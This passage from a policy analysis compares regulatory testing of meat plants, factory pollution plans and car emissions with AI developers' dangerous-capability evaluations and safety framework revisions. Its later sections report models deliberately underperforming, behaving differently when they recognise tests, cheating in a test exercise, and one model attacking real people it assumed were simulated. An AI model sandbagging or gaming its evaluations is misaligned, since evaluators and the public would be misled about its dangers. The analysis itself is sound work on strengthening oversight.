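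Finally, the rule has to specify whether the auditor may judge the test itself or only the firm's compliance with it. Suppose the factory's plan gives operators ten minutes to stop the tank from overflowing. An auditor who judges only compliance can time them and report that they took nine. The auditor needs wider authority to report that ten minutes is too long, or that the hazard analysis never mentions corrosion. EPA's rule requires audits to verify both that a company's procedures are adequate and that staff follow them.

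This wider job is harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second engineer can repeat at the same chimney. Experts may honestly disagree about whether ten minutes is enough, so paying auditors for agreeing with a second expert could teach them to give the conventional answer. A regulator could reward them for finding planted faults instead. Auditors should also leave the repairs to someone else, so they don't grade their own advice the next year.

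## Checking results the firm does not control: meat sampling, toxic releases and car emissions

In Gujarat, engineers exposed false audits by measuring the same chimneys again. A regulator can check a firm's self-written plan in the same way, by having someone else measure a result the plan is supposed to achieve. The firm cannot improve that result by editing the plan. But planning rules exist mostly where the state cannot readily measure safety, so the measurement usually covers only part of the danger.

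### A government test beside the plan

In 1993 hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and made more than 600 people ill with *E. coli* O157:H7. The outbreak led to the rule under which American meat plants write HACCP plans. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* describes how a government test was added to those plans. In 1995 FSIS, the meat inspection agency, proposed that slaughterhouses test for *Salmonella* every day and meet a target based on what the industry could already achieve. Meat companies objected that such targets contradicted HACCP's emphasis on prevention and that testing would be expensive. Consumer groups wanted even more testing, and many supported HACCP only because FSIS had assured them that the standards would be strong and regularly updated.

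The final rule has slaughterhouses test for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, and FSIS test for *Salmonella*. Under the original standards, an inspector took one sample each production day until a set was complete. According to GAO, a set ranged from 51 samples for chickens to 82 for steers.

A chicken plant passed if no more than 12 of its 51 samples contained *Salmonella*. If the samples were random, a plant with 20% of its chickens contaminated, the official limit, would pass 79% of the time. A plant at 30% would pass 20% of the time, and one at 40% would pass only 1% of the time. Unlike the hazard analysis in the plant's files, the test has a false pass rate that anyone can calculate.

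### Twenty months to a pass

By April 2002, 19 of the plants that FSIS had reviewed in depth after repeated *Salmonella* failures had completed a third set of tests. GAO reported that 14 had passed and five had failed. The 14 took an average of 608 days to go from their first failure to a pass, and the quickest took 340. They could keep selling meat throughout.

The government caused much of the delay. After a second failure, FSIS took an average of 96 days to begin its review and another 76 to send the plant a list of faults. The plants replied in 37 days. At one plant in the Dallas district, 18 months passed between the review and the end of the third set, partly because the plant asked for more time and partly because the district office did not follow its progress closely. An FSIS official told GAO that a plant may need considerable time to change its plan and validate the changes.

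Passing the third set is only weak evidence that a plant had improved. A chicken plant exactly at the limit would pass 79% of sets without changing anything, and 14 of the 19 plants (74%) passed the third set. But a plant at the limit would fail two sets in a row only about 4% of the time, so most of the plants that failed twice were probably over the limit, and some of them probably did improve.

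FSIS could also close a plant by withdrawing its inspectors, but it rarely kept one closed. GAO examined 60 suspensions for HACCP violations in three districts. FSIS had put 57 on hold, 28 of them the same day they were issued, so that the plants could operate while they made corrections. Its guidance limited most holds to 90 days, but they lasted ten months on average. A firm that expects this response has little reason to fear failing a test, even an accurate one.

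### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed the *Salmonella* standard three times. When FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors in 1999, the company sued. A federal appeals court ruled in the company's favour in December 2001. The law allowed FSIS to act against insanitary conditions in a plant, but the *Salmonella* could have been in the meat before Supreme Beef bought it. Failing the standard therefore did not prove that conditions in the plant were insanitary, and FSIS could not close a plant for that alone. The Consumer Federation of America believes the case weakened the agency's power to enforce its rules.

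The court had identified a real problem with measuring results, which depend on a firm's surroundings as well as its own work. But a grinding plant can choose its suppliers and test the meat they deliver. FSIS could also have sampled the meat on arrival and held the plant responsible only for any increase in contamination, but then the plant would have had no reason to buy cleaner meat.

After the ruling, failing the *Salmonella* standard could still lead officials to examine a plant's HACCP plan. FSIS guidance from July 2002 required a plant that failed twice to reassess its plan and then undergo an in-depth review. The standard, which officials had been able to enforce by closing plants, became mainly a way to decide which plans to examine first.

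### Published grades

FSIS now counts a poultry plant's positive samples over a moving 52-week window, places the plant in a category and posts the category on its website. It also uses the categories to decide which plants' food safety systems to examine in depth. A supermarket can see that a supplier is failing and buy elsewhere, and FSIS does not have to prove in court where the bacteria came from.

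In its 2024 proposal for new standards, FSIS said that the existing approach had reduced the share of poultry products contaminated with *Salmonella*. It is hard to say how much publication contributed, because failing plants also face closer examination. According to Food Safety Magazine, the reduction has not led to fewer illnesses.

One possible reason is that the standard counts contaminated samples regardless of how many bacteria they carry or how dangerous the strain is. A plant could halve its positive samples by eliminating light contamination and still make as many people ill. The 2024 proposal would have addressed this by banning the sale of raw chicken and turkey with more than 10 colony-forming units (roughly, cells) of *Salmonella* per gram, or with any detectable amount of the most virulent types, as CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* explains.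 Illness figures are also an imprecise measure of what slaughterhouses do, since food can become contaminated at many later points.

FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025. It said in its *Special Alert* (2025) that the public comments needed more consideration and that it would decide whether to update the existing standards. It scheduled a public meeting on the options for January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Hosts Salmonella Showdown for Poultry Producers*.

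In June 2026 FSIS announced a pilot project instead of a new standard. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) reports that plants can either measure *Salmonella* at points throughout their process or add a validated critical control point against it. Plants that choose to measure must count the bacteria, which supplies information that the current standard lacks. They may also ask to take fewer of the routine samples that the rules require. The pilot could teach plants a lot about their own processes, but the plants take the extra measurements themselves.

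### More samples for weaker controls

The government can also test more often where a firm has chosen a weaker plan. FSIS's 2003 listeria rule does this for ready-to-eat meat. A plant gets the lightest oversight if it treats the meat after cooking to kill listeria and uses an ingredient or process that stops it from growing. A plant that does only one of these can expect more government tests, and one that relies on sanitation alone can expect the most. If a deli meat or hot dog plant in that last group finds listeria on a surface that touches food, and finds it again after cleaning, it must hold its products and test them before sale.

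The plant remains free to choose, but a weak choice makes it more likely to be caught. Suppose that 2% of a plant's packs are contaminated. Two random samples a year have a 4% chance of including a contaminated pack, while 12 samples have a 22% chance. With 12 samples, the penalty needed to deter the plant from running that risk is less than a fifth as large as with two.

The rule's effect is hard to see in the number of illnesses. Data cited by the Consumer Federation of America show that listeria infections fell between 1996 and 2001, before the rule existed, and were almost the same in 2013 as in 2006–2008. Those figures cover all foods, so they don't prove the rule failed. But extra sampling does not seem to have made the weakest option unattractive, since according to Boar's Head much of the deli meat industry still chose it.

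Clean samples can also be falsely reassuring, as the government's samples from Boar's Head were. If inspectors take one pack a month and 2% of packs are contaminated, they have an 89% chance of finding no contamination in six months.

### Plans and toxic releases in 14 states

Pollution planning laws show the effect of plans more clearly than the meat rule, which introduced other measures at the same time. In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Other states did not, but factories in every state already reported their releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory.

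*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the register to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. It compared changes at plants that had to write plans with changes at those that did not. A national trend, such as cleaner technology or a recession, should affect both groups, so it would not by itself produce a difference between them.

Total releases, measured in pounds, fell more at plants that had to plan. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so it creates less waste. This is some of the best evidence that management-based regulation can improve results. It does not show that the plans were demanding, since managers may notice waste that is cheap to eliminate even when writing an easy plan. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may also have used other means to press factories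 to cut pollution.

The register is less independent than a government sample because factories supply the figures. A factory that processes or uses less than a set amount of a chemical, often 10,000 pounds a year, does not have to report it. Suppose a factory uses 12,000 pounds of one solvent and replaces half of it with another that is equally toxic. It now uses 6,000 pounds of each and reports neither, so its recorded releases fall to zero without any reduction in pollution. Bennear therefore also examined whether the planning laws led factories to report fewer chemicals. The evidence of changes at the source makes it less likely that releases fell only on paper, although factories report those changes themselves too.

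### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers must keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars below a limit. A laboratory test determines each model's official emissions. Drivers' fuel records show what the cars emit on the road, because burning a litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide each time. Researchers have compared the official and on-road figures for cars registered since 2001, which makes this comparison the clearest record of how a test changes over time.

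Regulators wrote the car emissions test, including the speeds, the procedure and the emission limits, but carmakers carried out the measurements and had latitude in how they did so. Under the old procedure, for example, they could run the laboratory at any temperature between 20°C and 30°C, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives the latest figures from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The gap in the table is the percentage by which road emissions exceed official ones, excluding plug-in hybrids.

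| Cars registered in | Laboratory test | Source of road figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2023 | New | Drivers' records | 12% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |

The old test became much easier between 2001 and 2016, although its procedure stayed largely the same. The European Union adopted its emission limits in 2009, and figures from ICCT (2024) imply a gap of about 18% between official and real-world emissions that year. The gap had grown by less than two percentage points a year before the limits, and it grew by nearly three a year afterwards. This is consistent with carmakers using more of their latitude once the official figure mattered more, but the growth began before the limits, and changes in how people drive may have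 contributed.

The new test, which Europe began introducing in September 2017, closed most of the gap. The two rows for 2018 show this best, because newer cars or different driving habits cannot explain such a large difference within one year. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected the gap to shrink by about half, but warned that the new test had its own loopholes and that the gap could grow again.

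The gap has grown slowly since then. In drivers' records, it was about 1.5 percentage points higher in 2023 than in 2021, and it appears to have levelled off in 2024. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance. In data from these meters, the gap was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. This one-point increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the data, which cover only 13% of the 2023 cars. The gap is larger in the meter data than in drivers' records, probably because the meter data include more company cars, whose drivers tend to use more fuel relative to the official figure.

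Estimates also vary with the data and method. An earlier European Commission report put the gap at 23.7% for petrol cars registered in 2021 and 18.1% for diesel cars, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The direction of change is more reliable than any one figure if researchers use the same source throughout.

The meters also allow comparisons between manufacturers. Díaz and colleagues found an average gap of 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. Some manufacturers may have used the test's flexibility more than others, but their cars and customers also differ, so the figures cannot show which ones did.

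### The plug-in hybrid assumption

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap. They can run on a battery or on fuel, so the official figure depends on the share of distance that regulators assume drivers cover on the battery. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the regulator assumes that drivers use the battery for 80% of the distance, the official figure is 30 grams. An owner who uses it for 20% emits 120 grams, four times as much.

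The average gap between plug-in hybrids' road and official emissions rose from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. The European Environment Agency published its newest data in September (EEA, 2026), and the campaign group Transport & Environment analysed them in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the official test. Their official emissions were about 15% lower than those of the previous year's cars, while their road emissions were 5% higher.

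The regulators' own assumption made this test easy. The test can also get easier without a change to the formula, because the assumed share of battery driving rises with a car's electric range. A carmaker that fits a bigger battery gets a lower official emissions figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

These errors affect climate policy because the limits apply to official emissions. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but their emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and emissions on the road by 1%.

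Regulators had planned to lower the assumed share of battery driving for plug-in hybrids on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the change until January 2030, according to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The Commission said the delay would maintain continuity and reduce paperwork. Carmakers had lobbied against the change. The regulator could leave the test uncorrected even though road data had shown how large its error was.

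An automatic correction would leave less room for delay. European law already requires the Commission to assess a mechanism that would use road data to adjust each carmaker's results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues propose starting as early as 2027 and lowering a carmaker's emission target in proportion to any growth in the gap between its road and official emissions. If road emissions rose by 5% relative to official ones, a target of 100 grams would fall to about 95. The carmaker would then gain little by exploiting the test, and nobody would have to prove it had done so. The penalties for banks' failed backtests work in a similar way.

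### What a quiet record can rule out

Carbon dioxide and *Salmonella* are suitable for outside measurement because every car emits the first and many chickens carry the second. Explosions at chemical plants are much rarer. Suppose a plant has run for ten years without one. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a ten-year quiet spell is e^(−10λ). That chance falls to 5% when

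λ = −ln(0.05) / 10 ≈ 0.3 per year.

If a plant has run for ten years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about 0.3 a year, or roughly one accident every three years. That record is good evidence against a higher rate, but it cannot distinguish a plant that would explode once in five years from one that would explode once in 10,000 years.

The bound is about three divided by the number of accident-free plant-years, so doubling that number halves the bound. To support a claim of one accident per 10,000 plant-years, a regulator would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. America's roughly 144 refineries would need more than 200 years to accumulate that many. Even then, the bound would apply to the average refinery, and a few could still be very dangerous.

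A regulator can learn more by testing the safeguards, which operators can set off as often as they like. Suppose the factory's hazard analysis is based on the tank's automatic shut-off failing one time in ten. If an inspector triggers it once a month for two and a half years and it works all 30 times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 10%, so the assumption is probably safe. It takes much longer to show with the same confidence that the alarm and the shut-off fail together in fewer than one test in 100. The inspector would need 299 joint tests without a double failure, or nearly 25 years of monthly visits.

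## Turning an AI capability threshold into a test

An inspector can test a tank's shut-off by triggering it. An AI developer can't directly test whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because that would mean letting a novice try. It has to give the model safer tasks and argue from the results.

Developers use a capability evaluation to test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's frontier safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer passes when the model scores low, because a low score suggests that the model lacks the ability, so the developer can release it without the extra safeguards. A test has a high false pass rate if dangerous models often score low on it.

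Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, contains an example. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with catastrophic results. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

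Each definition contains a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and how much help counts. All of these choices affect how easy the test is. An attacker who starts with a doctorate needs less help, so the same model appears to add less. If help counts only when the model can assist with every step, a model that is weak at one step passes, although a real attacker might pay somebody to do that step. Since "significantly" has no number attached, the developer can decide what it means after seeing the results. A reader could ask for a list of the steps a novice would have to complete to carry out an attack, showing which test covers each step and which steps have no test.

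For CB-1, Anthropic uses three kinds of automated proxy task, which stand in for parts of the real threat. In two long exercises, the model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. In a multiple-choice quiz, it answers virology questions that include images. In the third kind of task, it designs DNA fragments that could assemble into a virus and get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Specialists also try to get dangerous help from the model and grade what they receive.

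A proxy can overstate or understate a model's ability. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader for the DNA task may approve designs that would not work and reject some that might. In its card for the previous model, Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not check in experiments whether the model's biological designs would work. A developer can more easily keep a model's measured ability below the threshold by choosing proxies that are harder than the real job, or that test skills its models are known to lack. The best evidence that a developer has not done this would be a comparison showing that people who score well on a proxy also do well in the laboratory.

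Such evidence is slow to collect. When Anthropic (2026) revised its framework in February, it said that its models now do well on most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Good scores on those tests alone do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

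### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation may be the easiest way for a developer to get a pass, because it doesn't require changing the threshold, the tasks or the pass mark.

Refusals are the most obvious problem. Models on sale usually refuse to help with weapons, which lowers their scores, but an attacker may find a way around the refusals. For several of the CB-1 tests, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which predated the released model and had not been trained to refuse. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic states that it ran all these evaluations on the final version, so it is unclear which version produced which score.

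OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On a quiz about practical laboratory knowledge, an earlier model had refused or given a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 70 right. It scores 42% if refusals count as wrong answers, 60% if the testers leave them out and 72% if they count as successes. If the limit is 50%, the developer passes only when refusals count as wrong answers.

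The tools available to a model also affect its test results. OpenAI ran one quiz about laboratory protocols without web browsing so that the model could not look up the published answers. That was a sensible precaution, but a real attacker would have a browser. Anthropic later found that faulty tool calls had affected its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The effect was very small, but a worse fault could have produced a false pass.

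The number of attempts can change a score even more. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A model can score 10% on a test that allows one try and 65% on the same test with ten. How many tries a test should allow depends on the threat. Extra tries are more useful to an attacker who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In its hacking tests, OpenAI gives models 12 tries at competition puzzles but scores single tries on a test of consistency.

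Giving a model ten tries at each task does not always raise its score. If it solves the same 5 of 50 tasks every time and never solves the others, its score stays at 10%. Readers can tell whether this has happened only if the developer publishes results for each task and attempt. They could also ask how the score changes as the model gets more time and computing power. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not reached the model's limit.

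### Choosing the comparison group

A model's high score means little unless we know what people could do without the model. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps by giving it to some participants and giving others only ordinary resources. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Of the seven developers the institute examined, only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

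For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a trial on new chemical agents in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. It reported significant uplift. But groups this small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose five of the seven chemists with the model produced a workable plan and none of the three without it did. If the model made no difference, there would still be an 8% chance that all five successes fell in the larger group:

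21 / 252 ≈ 0.08.

The difference between 71% and zero is not significant at the usual 5% level. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as a pass therefore benefits from running a small trial. A trial of chemists with doctorates also does not directly measure how much people with basic training, the group CB-1 concerns, would gain.

A test can also miss a gradual change, depending on which tools the control group may use. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed with a search engine, 30% with last year's model and 40% with this year's. The new model adds 30 percentage points compared with the internet but only ten compared with the old model. If the developer always compares a new model with the last one and accepts a rise of ten points, five releases could take novices from 10% to 60% without a failed test. The standard would have drifted even though nobody had changed the pass mark.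 Comparing a model with those already on the market is reasonable because it shows what the release adds, but readers also need the comparison with the internet alone to see the total rise.

### Where the pass mark falls

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 20% on a test with 50 tasks, and its model solves five, a score of 10%. Because the 50 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might ask, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The developer passes if the rule uses the score but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. To pass the stricter rule, the model could solve at most four tasks.

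The table shows how often each rule would pass models of different ability, if the tasks are independent. The first two models are under the limit and the other two are over it.

| Share of tasks the model can really solve | Chance of a pass if the score must be below 20% | Chance of a pass if the upper bound must be below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 43% |
| 15% | 79% | 11% |
| 25% | 16% | 0.2% |
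| 30% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The strict rule almost never passes a model over the limit, but it also fails most models under it. A longer test eases this tradeoff. If the model solves 50 of 500 tasks, its score is still 10%, but the interval shrinks to roughly 7.5% to 13%, and the developer passes under both rules. The strict rule therefore gives a developer with a safe model a reason to build a longer test, while the rule based on the score does not.

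Many pass marks are based on human experts' scores, and the developer decides which experts to use. On OpenAI's protocol quiz, the median scientist with a doctorate scored 42% and a consensus of the experts scored 54%. A model passes by scoring below the mark, so a score of 48% would pass only if the mark were the consensus score. OpenAI's models scored below both. On another test, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of just 12 experts, so two or three people largely determine the mark.

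Between June and September, one of Anthropic's thresholds became easier to stay below. In June, a model reached "high concern" on the DNA test if it got past every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all five of the grader's criteria for all ten pathogens by every method. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, because under the June definitions a model could reach "high concern" without reaching "low concern", which already required all ten pathogens. Anthropic did not explain the change alongside the new definition. The change did not affect the decision on CB-1, since Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards to both models. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

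### Scores that are too high to be useful

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology exercises, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the virology quiz it scored 58%, while the experts averaged 22%. Recent Claude models have all scored far above the experts, so the expert average no longer helps distinguish one model from another.

Outside evaluators have the same problem. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did well enough that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that setting a limit by testing alone would require more hard tasks.

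Every capable model fails such a test, so the developer can't easily pass it. But the developer may replace it with something vaguer. High scores on the biology tests helped keep safeguards in place. But for a separate threshold, which covers models that could automate AI research, Anthropic stopped running many of its task-based tests after models beat the best human scores. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of how fast its research is going. It removes many of these measures from the public version of its risk report.

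Anthropic may well be right that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers, but an outsider cannot check staff impressions the way they could check a test score. Anthropic itself is less confident in this assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests stopped being informative. The September card describes the model's weaknesses as a researcher in general terms and quotes no specific examples. A reader could reasonably ask for examples chosen by a rule that Anthropic set before collecting them.

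### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

Developers still have to interpret the scores. In June, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the virology exercises, just under the 0.80 mark and lower than two earlier models. Anthropic found that the model had written shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn points under the grading scheme, and still treated it as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic discounted a score that would have helped it, but a less careful developer could use the same freedom to dismiss a score above the mark.

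When the evidence is unclear, a model's classification depends on the developer's default assumption. Anthropic wrote that it would have classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having high hacking ability because it could not rule that out. With the same results, a developer that required proof of danger before adding extra safeguards could have released either model without them.

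Anthropic did not apply this default to the stricter CB-2 threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach that threshold, but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. As a precaution, it restricted some of the model's biology abilities. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

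That conclusion depends heavily on a few specialists. Two of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it is comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3, but the mean is 2, the score for a model that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic published the individual ratings, so readers can see the disagreement.

Later in September, Anthropic assessed another model, Claude Opus 5.5, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic had also described Mythos 5.1 as a modest advance on Mythos 5. Comparing similar models saves work, but several modest advances can add up to a large one, as in the example of the novices.

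An outside evaluator can offer a second opinion, but it may depend on the developer for evidence. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which covered AI research rather than biology, drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It was unpaid, which removes a conflict of interest that food auditors face, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Publishing METR's first draft as well would show whether the edits mattered.

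### When the model recognises the test

A chicken carries the same bacteria whether or not an inspector samples it. Factory workers may clean up before an audit, but an unannounced visit can catch them. Testing an AI model without notice does not solve this problem, because the model may recognise a test from the wording of the task and behave differently.

A model that deliberately underperforms can falsely pass a capability test. Suppose a model could solve 30% of the tasks in the earlier example but deliberately fails half of those. Its success rate drops to 15%, and its chance of scoring below the 20% limit rises from 4% to 79%. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that models could underperform when told to, but had not found them doing so spontaneously. Anthropic's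 helpful-only models have since underperformed on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line explaining that the exercise measured agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single exercise, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

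In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also described the purpose, so the two findings may be consistent. If so, testers should worry less about whether a model can tell it is being tested and more about whether it can guess what the test measures.

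Developers can report how often models notice tests without knowing how much this affects the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's analysis found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Chinese models can recognise tests too.

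Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as simulated. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real. More generally, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

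Planted faults could show how well testers detect a model that deliberately underperforms, just as they could check a regulator's reviewers. A developer would tell some copies of a model to underperform, then see whether testers can identify those copies without being told which they are. This would measure only how well testers catch models told to underperform, which may be easier to catch than models that do so unprompted.

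### Fixing the test in advance

A developer could defend many of these choices either way. But if it chooses after seeing the scores, it can count the refusals, pick the experts and set the number of tries in whichever way produces a pass. Medical researchers have a similar freedom if they measure many outcomes in a trial and choose the main one afterwards. Trial registration removes that freedom by making them name the main outcome in a public record beforehand.

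*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

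Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the two successful trials were not among those 12, then 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success had they been free to choose the outcome afterwards. That is almost the same as the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin caution that they cannot show registration caused the fall. Every registered trial was also recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 such trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. For AI testing, the most useful evidence is the 12 trials with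 other positive results, because they show how many chances to claim success can be removed by fixing the outcome in advance.

An AI developer could register a test by filing a dated plan before the first run. The plan would list the threat model, tasks, model version, comparison group, tools, number of tries and method for counting refusals. It would set the pass mark and the developer's response if the model exceeds it. Some biology tasks are too dangerous to publish, so the developer could file those details with a regulator or an outside evaluator. The developer would also have to record every run, including abandoned ones.

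AI tests go out of date much faster than heart trials do, so a registered plan needs a way to change. The developer could register a new version of the test before using it and run the old one alongside it for a while. Anthropic did something like this when it updated its virology quiz. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old and 59% on the new, so the update reversed their ranking. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and it published both sets of scores, so readers can judge for themselves.

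Registration guards against drift and against choices made after the results are known, but it does not help if the test was easy from the start. A developer could register a plan that allows one try, weak tools and a generous limit, follow it exactly and pass. Someone else would have to test the same model with more tries and better tools to show that the test was too easy.

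## Revising and interpreting the test: AI developers since 2023

A developer that registers every detail of a test in advance can still rewrite the framework that sets out what the test is for. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy, five of them since February.

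A revision can change the list of hazards, the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards such a model needs, or what happens if the developer cannot provide them. Many revisions tighten one of these and loosen another, so the table gives a separate rating for each. A dash means no major change.

| Revision | Hazards | Threshold | Safeguards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
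| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Stricter: AI research added | Looser: self-replication no longer triggers safeguards | Looser: fewer fixed requirements | Looser: wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | – | Stricter: another weapons threshold added | Clearer: more detail for AI research | – |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | – | – | Looser: fewer insiders to guard against | – |
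| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Mixed: sabotage added, nuclear and radiological weapons removed | Looser: lower AI research threshold removed | Current ones kept, future ones looser | Looser: promise to pause removed |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | – | Clearer: progress must double, not productivity | – | Clearer: company may still choose to pause |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | – | Mixed: less harm needed, but more help | – | – |
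| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | – | Clearer: a steady pace of progress does not count | – | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser: persuasion removed | Clearer: two risk levels instead of four | – | Looser: may relax requirements if a rival lacks safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Stricter: deceptive AI added | – | Clearer: a security level for each threshold | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Stricter: harmful manipulation added | – | Stricter: safety case before some internal uses | – |

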